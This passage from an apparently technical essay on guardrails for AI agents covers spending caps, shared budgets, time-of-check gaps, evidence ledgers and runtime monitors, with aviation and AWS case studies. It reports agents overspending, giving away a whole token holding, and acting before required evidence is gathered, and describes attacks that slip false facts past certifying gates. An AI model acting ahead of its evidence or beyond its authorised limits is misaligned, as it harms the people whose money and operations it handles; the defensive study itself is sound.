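The Lobstar Wilde agent is a good test of these distinctions. It sent a stranger its entire token holding instead of the intended $300 or so. The size of the loss is uncertain. According to ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*, the 53 million tokens were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them and reached $442,000 only after the story had spread. The recipient sold them all within about 15 minutes and received about $40,000 because there were few buyers.

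If the wallet had capped each transfer at 100,000 tokens, worth about $470 at the time, it would have refused the agent's transfer, which was 530 times that limit. The check wouldn't have depended on how many tokens the agent had just bought, what it held before, or what a token was worth. The cap's dollar value would have varied, reaching more than $800 at the peak, but that is a minor problem compared with losing everything.

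A $500 cap would also have stopped the transfer, as long as the wallet used the right token amount and roughly the right price. One commenter quoted by ITC.ua guessed that the software had read millions of tokens as thousands. The developer's account points to a different cause, but a cap check that made this mistake would have counted 53,000 tokens, worth $250, and allowed the transfer.

Neither cap depends on whether a gift is sensible, so the agent could still have sent $300 to anyone with a sad story, repeatedly, until it reached a budget. The developer, Nik Pash, advises people who want lively agents to give the agents no guardrails and not to tell them what they can't do. A cap in the wallet is compatible with at least the second part of that advice, because it limits transfers without adding anything to the agent's instructions.

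### Several agents, one budget

A budget can also fail when every agent reads it correctly. Suppose five purchasing agents share a budget with $6,000 remaining. All five check the balance at the same moment, and each places a $5,000 order. Every order passes the budget check, and together they commit $25,000, which is $19,000 more than remains. The balance was correct when the agents read it, but the first order made it stale for the other four.

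*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. One of the paper's two remedies is to split the budget into separate quotas, here $1,200 for each agent. This is safe, but no agent could then place a $5,000 order, even though the company has the money. The other remedy is a single ledger that checks the total whenever an agent commits to a payment.

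*AESP* uses a ledger and an isolated process that compares each request with the remaining budget and reserves the money if it fits. The process does both in one indivisible step, during which it handles no other request. The first agent's $5,000 fits within $6,000, so the process reserves it and $1,000 remains. The second request exceeds the remaining $1,000 and goes to the owner for review, as do the other three. The outcome is the same even if all the agents are still using the old $6,000 balance.

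Khan measured the difference with agents that spend money on calls to language models. Agents that shared a budget without coordination overspent in all 30 trials. Three versions with proper coordination never overspent in 30 trials each. One of them used an ordinary counter with a lock, which lets only one agent use it at a time. The remedy is simple, but programmers forget it, and 11 of the incidents in Khan's catalogue involve this kind of race between agents.

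An agent often has to reserve money for calls before it knows their exact cost. Khan's default method reserves four to six times their final cost, which is safe but can block work that the budget could have covered.

Releasing a reservation is harder than making one. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe how a lost message can lead agents to overspend a budget. In the purchasing example, an agent reserves $5,000 and sends the payment, but the reply never arrives. After a while the software treats the missing reply as a failed payment, much as an agent might treat an empty stock field as zero, and returns the $5,000 to the budget. Another agent spends it, and then the first payment goes through, so the agents have spent $10,000 from a budget of $6,000.

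Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep the money reserved until there is proof that the payment succeeded or failed, however long that takes. *AESP* similarly never releases a reservation once the agent has a signed payment, because the agent could still send it. If nobody can ever establish what happened, the money stays reserved, so a company that follows this rule has a smaller usable budget but never exceeds its real one.

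### What a budget does to legitimate work

Wang sets targets for *AESP*, such as stopping at least 90% of unauthorised payments while holding up no more than 5% of legitimate ones, but reports no measurements against them. Uddin and colleagues report measurements for *APEX*, a system in which agents pay for each request to a data service. They simulated the payments on a single machine, with a price of $10 per request and a daily budget of $100.

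Across six scenarios, the budget cut total spending by 27.3%, from $550 to $400. The average success rate fell from 66.7% to 52.8%, but two of the scenarios are attacks with reused or forged payment tokens, which should fail, so the results for individual scenarios are more informative than the average.

| Scenario | Spending without the budget | Spending with it | Success without it | Success with it |
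|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | $200 | $100 | 100% | 50% |
| Overspending | $150 | $100 | 100% | 67% |
| Other four combined | $200 | $200 | 50% | 50% |

Of the $150 saved, $100 came from refusing normal requests. The system could not distinguish these from wasteful ones and stopped paying after the tenth request. The budget worked as guaranteed, but both the savings and the lost work resulted from setting it at $100 a day. A daily budget of $200 would have let every normal request through and saved nothing in any of the six scenarios.

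## Checks on the evidence behind an action

An evidence check tests the readings behind an order. It could hold the $7,000 order for 280 units, which the spending limit allows, because the stock count is a week old or comes from another warehouse. Such checks catch errors that no spending limit can, but they test only properties such as a reading's age and source, so a false reading can still pass.

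### Four properties of a reading

A stock reading of 220 units is current if it describes the stock now, and authentic if it came unaltered from the source it names. It is about the right entity if it describes the part and warehouse in question, and true if the shelf holds 220 units.

Software can test for currency, authenticity and the right entity without anyone going near the shelf. It needs a timestamp, a digital signature (a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce), and identifiers for the part and the warehouse. Suppose the shelf holds 480 units, but the scale under it has jammed at 220. Every minute the scale sends 220 with the present time, a valid signature and the right part number. The reading passes every one of these tests and is off by 260 units:

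current and authentic and about the right entity ⇏ true

Wrong data can pass evidence checks. Moonwell's $1.12 price for cbETH was wrong even though it was current, came from the source the protocol was set up to use, and was for the right token. Strict checks will also hold back some correct orders, since a week-old, unsigned count may still be right.

The table applies the tests to the six kinds of corrupted reading.

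| Kind | What can catch it | How it can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Stale value | Test of the date | The source puts a new date on an old value |
| Forged value | Test of the signature | The forger has a valid login to the source |
| Wrong entity | Test of the identifiers | Someone filed the count under the wrong part |
| Wrong unit | A required unit field | The field contains the wrong unit |
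| Missing value | A rule that the field must not be empty | The source fills the gap with a zero |
| Wrong value | Nothing that comes with the reading | The jammed scale |

### The gap between checking and acting

Data that was correct when an agent checked it can become wrong before the agent uses it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. An agent reasons between tool calls, so a long run contains many gaps in which this can happen.

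Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench from 66 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks that need at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks could go wrong if something changed after an early call had read it. They then tried three defences on an agent running GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate check-then-act steps reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
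- A monitor that watched for risky pairs of tool calls caught only 14% of the vulnerable plans. GPT-4o had listed the risky pairs from the tools' descriptions, without knowing the task.
- Fusing two calls into a single operation cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks.

All three together reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, a drop of two or three runs on 66 tasks, and shortened the gap by 95%. The improvement is hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't explain how the 12% fits with the 55 vulnerable plans, which would be 83%.

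Whether a gap of 1.7 seconds matters depends on how often the facts change. Suppose the stock record changes at random times, on average once every two hours. The chance that a reading of age t is out of date is then

P(stale) = 1 − e^(−t / 2 hours)

This comes to a chance of about one in 4,000 that the count changes during a 1.7-second gap, and one in 100,000 for the fused version. The chance rises to 8% after ten minutes and 39% after an hour. Fusing calls is therefore mainly useful against an attacker who can time a change to fall in the gap. Without an attacker, a count that the agent read fifty tool calls ago is a greater risk. Fusing also prevents the model from reasoning between the two calls, so it doesn't suit a task where the agent has to see the count before deciding what to do.

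There is little research on the problem. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by topic and put only two under time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). According to the survey, a study of browser agents and work on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, describe essentially the same race but share no vocabulary. As an example from a real product, the survey reports that early versions of Claude Code could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it.

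### Expiry times, version numbers and re-reading

The simplest defence is an expiry time. The guardrail rejects any reading older than a set age, and the agent has to take a new one. Suppose changes come at random and the company accepts a 5% chance of using outdated data. If the stock record changes every two hours on average, a count should expire after about six minutes. A price list that changes once a month on average could last a day and a half at the same risk. But if deliveries always arrive at 9 a.m., a count from 8:58 is of little use at 9:02, and the company should make every earlier count expire at nine.

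A version number is more exact. Many databases can assign one to each record and increase it with every change. The agent's call then includes a condition, such as ordering 280 units only if the stock record is still at version 17. If the record is now at version 18, the guardrail rejects the order, even if the agent read the count three seconds ago. An order based on yesterday's count goes through if the record hasn't changed since.

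The guardrail itself can also reread the value just before the order runs, as *LEANGUARD* does with its snapshot. It then has to test the order against the new value. If it reads 480 but checks only that the count is fresh, the order for 280 still goes out.

These defences close the gap completely only when the check and the action happen in one indivisible step. The purchasing agent can't do both in one step, because its stock records are in the company's database and its order goes to a supplier's system. The company can get most of the benefit by recording the order as pending in its own database, in the same step that tests the version number. A second agent that reads the stock a moment later will then see the pending order and won't duplicate it.

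All of these methods compare the reading with the record, so they miss a delivery that the clerk hasn't entered.

### A freshness check that went stale

A large AWS outage in October 2025 began with a freshness check that ran too early. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that manage the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. A planner keeps writing new plans for which servers should receive traffic, and three independent workers apply them. Before starting on a plan, a worker checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

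On the night of October 19, one worker passed this check and then ran into unusual delays. While it kept retrying, the planner produced many newer plans. A second worker applied one of these to every address and then started deleting much older plans. At that moment the slow worker reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. The second worker's clean-up then deleted the old plan, and with it every IP address for the service in that region. None of the workers could repair the records after that, so engineers had to fix them by hand. DynamoDB's connection problems lasted nearly three hours, and other services were affected into the next afternoon.

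No language model took part. The slow worker's information was correct when it checked, but it took too long to act on it. AWS had made each write a transaction, so two workers could not leave an address half updated, but the worker compared plan ages before the transaction rather than inside it. If each write had required a newer plan than the one in place, the old plan could not have replaced the new one, however long the delay. An agent that checks stock at the start of a long job and places the order at the end has the same weakness.

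### A new date on an old value

In another case, an update made a date current without making the value current. Aave is a lending protocol like Moonwell, and it accepts as collateral a token called wstETH, whose exchange rate rises slowly as it earns interest. If someone could push that rate up artificially, they could borrow more than their collateral was worth. Aave therefore caps the rate. The cap starts from a stored exchange rate and grows from the stored date at a fixed maximum pace:

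cap = stored rate × (1 + maximum growth per year × years since the stored date)

By March 2026 the stored rate was more than a year old. The date was old too, so the two still matched and the cap was well above the market rate. The old pair did borrowers no harm, but LlamaRisk, a risk adviser to Aave, has pointed out that a cap that is too loose offers little protection against manipulation.

On March 10, a new automated agent made its first update, moving the stored date to seven days before the update. The stored rate had to rise by 6.1% to match that date, but a safety rule limited increases to 3% every three days. The rate therefore rose by only 3%, which left it roughly 2.9% too low for its new date (1.03 / 1.061 ≈ 0.971). A week's growth added almost nothing to the resulting cap. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* puts the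 cap at about 1.194, against a market rate of about 1.228.

Aave now undervalued the collateral, so some sound loans appeared to have too little of it. Chaos Labs, which ran the system, reports in its *Post-Mortem* that outsiders liquidated about 10,938 wstETH and gained about 499 ETH, though Aave was left with no bad debt. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* values the liquidated collateral at about $26.6 million.

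The update would have passed a test of the date alone, because its date was only a week old. The 3% rule, which was meant to limit bad updates, made matters worse by cutting a good correction in half. LlamaRisk argues that a trial run would have exposed the error, since comparing the proposed cap with the live rate was enough to reveal it. Chaos Labs says it will add this comparison before updates go out. However, it is wary of a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations whenever the cap drops below the live rate, because the cap is supposed to be below the live rate when someone has inflated that rate.

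### A ledger of evidence

An agent can also act on a reading that is current and authentic but describes something else. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents establish the right facts before they act. In its main example, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge, C2. Before refunding it, the agent has to establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund now, and that its amount matches the request.

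Suppose the agent looks up a different charge, C1, and finds an amount of $49.99. C2 is also for $49.99, so the refund would be correct. But the agent doesn't know that, because it has only looked at C1. The benchmark keeps an evidence ledger, which lists each fact the agent has established along with the source and the thing the fact describes. If the record of C2 contains everything the agent needs, the ledger develops like this:

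| Fact needed about C2 | After a lookup of C1 | After a lookup of C2 |
|---|---|---|
| It is a duplicate | Missing | Established |
| It qualifies for a refund now | Missing | Established |
| Its amount is $49.99 | Missing, because the $49.99 belongs to C1 | Established |

An action a counts as supported only if

every fact in R(a) is established before a

where R(a) is the set of facts that the action requires. The same rule covers later steps. If the refund returns the reference number R42, the agent's message to the customer has to quote R42 and not a number from some other refund.

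This standard is stricter than Sheng and colleagues' evidence-grounding defect, because an agent that refunds the right amount by luck still fails it. The stricter standard makes sense for a guardrail, which has to allow or block an action before anyone knows its outcome.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

SafeActBench has 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 of them, the agent only has to judge whether a described action should go ahead. In 175, it has to investigate and then take no action. The remaining 395 require one or more actions. SafeActBench tested five models, each in two harnesses, three times per case. A program scored the logs without any judgement from a language model.

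The table gives the results for each model in the harness associated with its own family.

| Model | Correct when only judging | Correct on single actions | Acted too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% |

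Among single-action runs in which the agent attempted an action, the last column gives the share where it acted before its evidence was complete. Agents can evidently tell whether an action is justified when given the facts, but they often fail to collect those facts themselves. Harder cases don't explain the gap. When Lin and colleagues gave three of the configurations the same single-action cases in both forms, each configuration judged at least 95% correctly but carried out at most 52% correctly.

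Once an agent had all the evidence, it acted correctly in at least 93% of runs in nine of the ten configurations, and in 83% in the tenth. A guardrail that only made agents wait for complete evidence could therefore prevent many of the failures. However, the agents never saw the list of required facts, so some may have acted early because they had a different idea of how much evidence was enough.

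In a further test of 43 cases on three configurations, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, so the agents should not have acted. They still acted in about half the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they called the tool that should have returned the record, though not necessarily before acting. Telling the agents in a system message that missing evidence does not make an action safe had no clear effect.

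Oddly, agents acted in fewer cases when the requester assured them that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The number fell from between 20 and 23 to between 6 and 10. Agents seem to react more to a claim that conflicts with what they find than to a missing record alone, which is a reason to have ordinary software check for missing records.

### Deciding what evidence a call needs

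A guardrail that holds a call until its evidence is complete needs a list of required facts. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ECLoop, a system that has a language model draft this list for each job. ECLoop works with coding agents, which often change a function before checking what else in the program depends on it.

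In ECLoop, the model reads a bug report and proposes conditions the agent must meet before an edit goes through, such as inspecting every function that calls the one it wants to edit. Ordinary code matches these conditions to actual functions and files, and drops any that it can't check. ECLoop logs what the agent opens and runs, holds each edit until the log meets the conditions, and shows the agent a list of what is still missing.

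On 500 real software bugs, ECLoop raised the share that agents fixed by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points across two models and two harnesses. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from 56.2% to 68.0% in one harness. The agents also used 1.4% to 12.1% less text, apparently because they spent less effort on unproductive edits. In a smaller test on 100 bugs, removing the hold lowered the share fixed by ten points, as did replacing the structured conditions with a plain-language summary. Removing the reminders lowered it by five. The alternative of having the agent review its own finished work made results slightly worse.

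ECLoop releases an edit after three holds, even if evidence is still missing. Agents fixed a few bugs only without ECLoop, and Xu and colleagues trace these cases to such releases. Releasing the edit may be acceptable for code, which a company can test before using it, but a purchasing agent shouldn't be able to place an order without the required evidence by trying a fourth time. ECLoop also has the same model draft the conditions and do the work, so the conditions may omit what the model would have overlooked anyway.

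For a tool whose calls always mean the same thing, people can settle the list of conditions once and reuse it. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested how well a model could draft such lists alone. For 12 tools, GPT-5.4 found 46% of the 50 conditions that experts considered necessary, or 88% counting near matches. A round of attacks on the drafts, followed by less than a minute of expert time per tool, raised this to 100%. For a purchasing tool with a handful of conditions, such as the right part, an approved supplier and an up-to-date count, this is very little work compared with the harm that missing one could cause.

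### Who vouches for the evidence

Zhang and colleagues hold that a model's own words are never evidence. Their evidence-carrying agents work from screenshots, documents and web pages, where a model can easily misread a figure. When the model proposes a call, separate programs examine the page for each fact the call requires. One reads the page's code, another recognises the text in the screenshot, and a third reads the description that browsers supply for blind users.

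Each program can issue a certificate, which records the fact, its position on the page, its source, the time, the program's confidence and whether the source is trusted. A gate runs the call only if every required fact has a certificate. If the evidence is merely incomplete and the action is reversible, the gate prompts the user.

The chance that the gate wrongly allows a call is at most

δ(list) + δ(bypass) + Σ ε

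where δ(list) is the chance that the list omits a fact that matters, δ(bypass) the chance that something gets around the gate, and each ε the chance that a program certifies an unsupported fact. If an order rests on three unsupported facts with an ε of 1% each, and the other terms are 2% and 0.5%, the bound is 5.5%. The formula also makes clear where to spend effort. Better text recognition can't help much if the list itself omits half of what matters.

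In a test with 200 tasks, the gate stopped all 140 unsafe actions and allowed all 60 legitimate tasks. In a live browser, it again let no unsafe action through, but agents completed only 85.7% of legitimate tasks. These results depend on how well the certifying programs withstand attack. Before the researchers repaired four weaknesses, 15% of 1,500 attacks on those programs got a false fact past the gate. Afterwards, none of 1,700 did. In a separate stress test of the page reader, however, 428 of 600 attacks on the page's hidden structure succeeded. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the system would resist new kinds of attack.

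Evidence in the form of business documents, such as change tickets or risk assessments, needs a different kind of check. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a gate that scores each document on its authority, freshness, signature and consistency with other evidence, and accepts those that score above a threshold. Each rule requires accepted documents of particular types, so several weak documents can't replace an approved change ticket. If a required type is missing, or no rule covers the action, the gate sends the action to a person.

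On 60,000 artificial cases, the gate decided 98.9% correctly and allowed nothing that it should have stopped. Without the evidence requirement, it wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases. The test's correct answers follow the same evidence rules the gate enforces, so its high accuracy is not surprising.

A set of 150 cases based on European and Austrian law is more informative, because two people decided the correct answers independently and agreed on every one. VeriWeave again allowed nothing that it should have stopped, but it referred 30 of the 80 permissible actions to a person. A general-purpose language model, Gemma 4 31B, referred only one of the 80 and also allowed nothing wrongly. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues see VeriWeave's additional referrals as a tradeoff for decisions that an auditor can reproduce exactly, and suggest more specific policies to reduce them.

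### Tying the evidence to one exact call

Good evidence for one order doesn't help if the agent then sends a different one. A guardrail may verify an order for 20 units, but the agent could then change the quantity to 280 before sending it, or send the order for 20 twice. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this by binding everything to a manifest, a record of one exact action.

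The manifest contains digests, short codes that change if any detail of the action changes. It covers three kinds of authority. First, each sensitive field needs its own authority, so a supplier's email might be allowed to fill in a delivery date but never the field for the manager's approval. Second, the action's effect needs authority. For a code change, the effect is the exact difference it makes to the files. Third, the call itself needs authority, for which the system issues a single-use permission. If the quantity in an order changes from 20 to 280, the digests no longer match and the gate rejects the order. A second copy of the order fails because the permission has already been used.

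The manifest also records the system's state at the time of the check, so a code change that passed against one version of a program can't run against another. This applies the version-number defence to the whole action.

In 400 runs with coding agents, no field, effect or call got past the gate without authority, and the agents safely completed the task in 231. Of the other runs, 73 failed because the system couldn't interpret the agent's output, and in 61 the effect never received authorisation. In the remaining 35, the gate authorised the action and it ran, but it didn't accomplish the task. As Santos-Grueiro acknowledges, an action can match exactly what the gate approved and still be wrong.

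Each of these systems moves trust from the agent to something else.

| System | What it ties to a call | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| ECLoop | A log of what the agent opened and ran | The drafted conditions, and the agent's understanding of what it opened |
| Evidence-carrying agents | A certificate for each required fact | The certifying programs and the list of facts |
| VeriWeave Govern | Accepted documents of the required types | The policies, keys, identity system and sources of evidence |
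| Context-to-Execution Integrity | Exact fields, exact effect, one-time permission | The host software, the approval records and the code that validates effects |

Any of these systems, if adapted for purchasing, could accept the jammed scale's reading. It could confirm that the agent looked up the right part, that the count was fresh and signed, and that the order was the one it had checked. Unless another record contradicted the count, it would have no evidence that the shelf holds 480 units.

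### Evidence lost between agents

When several agents share a job, evidence can also be lost before any gate tests it. Li and Wang compared three ways of organising the same bank compliance work. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, three agents worked in sequence, each passing only a written summary to the next. In the third, a coordinating agent assigned tasks to specialists and received only their reports.

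In cases where dividing the work meant that a fact had to pass through two handoffs, the single agent running Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, lost none of the 16 relevant facts it found. The sequence of agents lost 9 of 16. The coordinated group found more relevant facts, 26, but lost 22 of them. With gpt-4.1-mini, a stronger model, the sequence and the group lost only one fact each, out of 30 and 18.

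When a summary left out a sign of risk, such as a hidden owner of the customer's company, the deciding agent failed to raise the alarm. When it left out a fact that cleared the customer, such as a date of birth that didn't match the person on a watch list, the deciding agent raised a false alarm. Making the deciding agent more cautious can't fix both problems.

The samples are small, the models are old, and the agents got only 8 of 596 cases entirely right, so lost facts were far from their only problem. Li and Wang say they haven't shown the effect in the strongest models, and better handoff instructions might reduce it. They suggest fixed rules for what a summary must contain.

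In a warehouse, an inventory agent might find a count of 220 from Monday and a delivery on Tuesday, but report only that stock is at 220. The ordering agent's guardrail can't check whether the count is current because the report doesn't include its date. If the inventory agent had to pass on the ledger entry itself, with its source, time and part number, the guardrail could reject the count as out of date.

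## Independent readings and runtime monitors

A jammed scale can send a fresh, signed count of 220 for the right part while the shelf holds 480 units. No test of that reading alone will reveal the error, but comparing it with a reading that doesn't depend on the scale can. Two checks are independent to the extent that the same fault does not make both wrong.

### The arithmetic of shared faults

Suppose each of two stock readings is wrong one time in 100. If their faults are unrelated, both are wrong at once with probability

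0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one time in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of the faults have a common cause, a single fault that misleads both readings, such as a typing error in a database that feeds both. The probability becomes

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)² = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

where p is the error rate of each reading and β is the share of faults they have in common. Both readings are now wrong about one time in 925, nearly 11 times as often as before. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model.

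Shared faults are also harder to detect, because a common cause usually gives both readings the same wrong number. Two unrelated faults seldom produce the same wrong number, so comparing the readings still reveals most of them. Over 1,000 orders, the reading the agent uses is wrong about ten times. Comparing it with the other reading exposes about nine of those errors and misses the one with a common cause. The comparison also stops about nine orders for which the agent's reading was right and the other was wrong.

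Adding a third reading with the same weakness hardly helps. If the shared faults affect all three readings, all three are wrong about one time in 1,000, compared with one in 925 for two. Cutting the shared faults from a tenth of each reading's faults to a hundredth would help far more, since two readings would then both be wrong only about one time in 5,000.

A company rarely knows β, but it can list the likely faults and work out which of its sources each one would make wrong. The table shows this for four ways of checking the count of 220, assuming that the scale feeds the stock database.

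| Second reading | The scale jams | A clerk mistypes the count | The agent uses the wrong warehouse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same query again | Misled | Misled | Misled |
| A second agent that queries the same database | Misled | Misled | Correct if it looks up the code itself |
| A count worked out from deliveries and sales | Correct | Correct | Misled if it uses the same code |
| A person who counts the shelf | Correct | Correct | Correct |

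Using a second agent as a check guards against only one fault in three here. If it runs on the same model as the first, it may misread the same ambiguous label.

### Cross-checks, votes and plausibility tests

The simplest use of a second reading is a cross-check. Suppose someone counted 300 units last week, and the records since then show deliveries of 260 and sales of 80, so the shelf should hold 480. The guardrail compares this with the scale's reading of 220 and holds the order if the difference exceeds a tolerance, perhaps 20 units to allow for breakage and late entries. Comparing two sources doesn't show which one is wrong, so the order has to wait for more evidence.

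With three sources, the guardrail can follow the majority. If the scale gives 220, the records give 480 and a camera gives 478, it can take the median, 478, and continue. The median works better than the average, 393, which would lead the agent to order 107 units instead of about 20.

Voting can fail when two wrong readings agree and outvote the correct one, and with three sources this can happen with any of three pairs. With the error rates above, at least two of the three sources are wrong about one time in 800. Voting does keep the system working through most single faults, which is valuable for a machine that can't stop. A purchasing agent can usually wait, so comparing two well-chosen sources may be enough.

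Other tests need no second source. A range test rejects values outside fixed bounds, such as a negative count or one above the shelf's capacity, but it would pass both 220 and 480. A rate-of-change test compares the reading with an earlier one. If the warehouse has never sold more than 40 units a day, a fall from 480 to 220 overnight is suspicious. After a week without a reading, the permitted fall is 280 units, so the same count passes. The test could also reject a correct count after a bulk sale.

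A limit on how fast the count may change won't catch a scale that jammed long ago, because its count no longer changes. Catching it requires a check that flags a count that stays the same while the company records sales.

A before-and-after comparison checks whether an action had the expected effect. If 20 units arrive and the count remains at 220, something is wrong with the count. Comparing the wallet's balance before and after the purchase, and doing so before the gift, would have exposed the Lobstar Wilde error in time to prevent the loss. When a single action does all the damage, the comparison comes too late to stop it and can only prevent the next one.

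### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Relying on one reading contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft soon after takeoff in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. On both flights, a sensor reported a falsely high angle, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to climb. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), lists the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue in its review of the aircraft.

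The aircraft carried two such sensors, but MCAS acted on only one at a time. An earlier design required both a high angle and an unusually high g-force, the load that pilots feel in a sharp manoeuvre. A broken angle sensor doesn't affect a g-force reading, so the two conditions were largely independent. To improve handling, Boeing later extended MCAS to low-speed flight, where the g-force is normal, and dropped the second condition, which removed a check on the angle sensor.

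The next two issues on the FAA's list concern MCAS's repeated commands and its authority over the tail surface it moved. MCAS could move the surface further than the original safety analysis had assumed, and it could do so repeatedly. An agent with a high spending limit per transaction and no total budget has similar freedom.

The repaired MCAS compares both sensors. According to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, it ignores their readings when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and it can give only one nose-down command each time the angle becomes too high. The software can't determine which sensor is right when they conflict, so it does nothing. Doing nothing is a reasonable default because regulators judged the aircraft would be stable enough without MCAS. Holding an order is a similar default, and works as long as the warehouse has enough stock to cover the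 delay.

### Three sensors on Qantas Flight 72

The Airbus A330 on Qantas Flight 72 had more protection and still failed. It had three air data units, each of which supplied its own angle of attack. On 7 October 2008, the plane was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one unit began to send intermittent wrong values, or spikes, for every quantity it measured, according to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport safety investigators.

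The flight computers had a rule for such cases. They compared the three angles and, when all three agreed, used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2. If either of those two stood out, the computers ignored the current values and used a remembered good value for 1.2 seconds. The rule failed in the following steps:

1. Unit 1 put the wrong label on some of its data. The code for an altitude of 37,012 feet went out as an angle of attack of 50.625 degrees.
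2. The computers compared this angle with the other two, found that it stood out, and switched to the remembered value.
3. The spike ended, but the computers continued to use the remembered value until the 1.2 seconds were over.
4. Another spike was under way at that moment, and the computers accepted it as valid.
5. An angle of 50 degrees would mean that the wings were losing lift, so the computers pushed the nose down to protect the aircraft.

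The aircraft dropped 650 feet. Less than three minutes later, the same sequence caused a second dive of 400 feet. The two dives injured 119 of the 315 people on board, some of whom hit the ceiling.

The comparison worked, since the angles from units 2 and 3 differed from the false one. The fault was in the rule for what to do next, which treated a spike as a single brief event and started using the source again after a fixed time. FlightGlobal reports that the investigators called the algorithm "very effective" except in one case, when spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the design in the early 1990s without considering frequent spikes. Having more than one flight computer didn't help, because they all used the same rule, which made it a common cause of failure.

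The faulty unit had also been sending bad data for two minutes before the first dive. By then, the autopilot had disconnected and the pilots were getting contradictory warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast. The angle-of-attack rule did not take any of this into account.

A software guardrail can make the same mistake. It might reject the scale's reading of 220 because the records imply 480, use 480 for the next hour, and then accept whatever the scale sends. If the scale sends 220 again, the order for 280 units goes through this time. A safer rule would stop using the scale after the first serious disagreement until someone has inspected it. An agent can also encounter an error like the mislabelled altitude, where a correct number is attached to the wrong quantity, if it receives a stock count from another warehouse.

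Some of the aviation experience doesn't transfer. The A330's air data units were separate devices, so a hardware fault in one usually didn't affect the others. A company's stock page, sales dashboard and forecasting tool may all copy the same database, so three matching numbers may not be independent readings. Aircraft also need a value at every moment, which is why the computers fell back on a remembered one, but most orders can wait an hour.

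The two cases also differ in their physical limits, since an airliner in steady cruise can't have an angle of attack of 50 degrees but a warehouse can easily hold 220 units. Even so, the aircraft's designers couldn't simply discard high angles, because the protection exists to respond to them. Similarly, a guardrail that ignores every unusually low stock count will also miss the real shortages the agent is supposed to fix.

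### Monitors that watch a whole run

The data was bad for two minutes before the first dive, which suggests that a guardrail could detect more from the history of a run than from one reading. Several recent monitors for AI agents use this history, though each checks for a different signal.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, carries out all three of Naik and colleagues' checks, although they describe their guardrails as rule-based. It receives the conversation so far, the available tools and the proposed calls. The checks recovered about a fifth of one agent's failed runs. Across six models, they raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points, more than safety instructions in the prompt did for any of them. The check for skipped tools is the most relevant to readings, as it could stop an order that the agent proposes without looking up the stock. If the agent has looked up the stock and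 received 220, this check would not stop the order.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the probability that a run will stay safe. An expert first reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The researchers record practice runs and estimate the chance that state i leads to state j as

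P(i → j) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

where n_ij is the number of times j followed i, n_i is the number of times anything followed i, and k_i is the number of states that could follow it. Adding one prevents the monitor from treating a possible but unseen step as impossible. The monitor then calculates the chance of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes when it falls below a threshold.

They tested this on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

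| Response when the chance of staying safe falls below 90% | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it replan | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Stopping the agent prevented nearly all the unsafe behaviour but also most of the work. In simulated driving, *ProbGuard* gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a collision, but the threshold that gave this much warning also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the only tested threshold with no false alarms, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, depending on the scenario.

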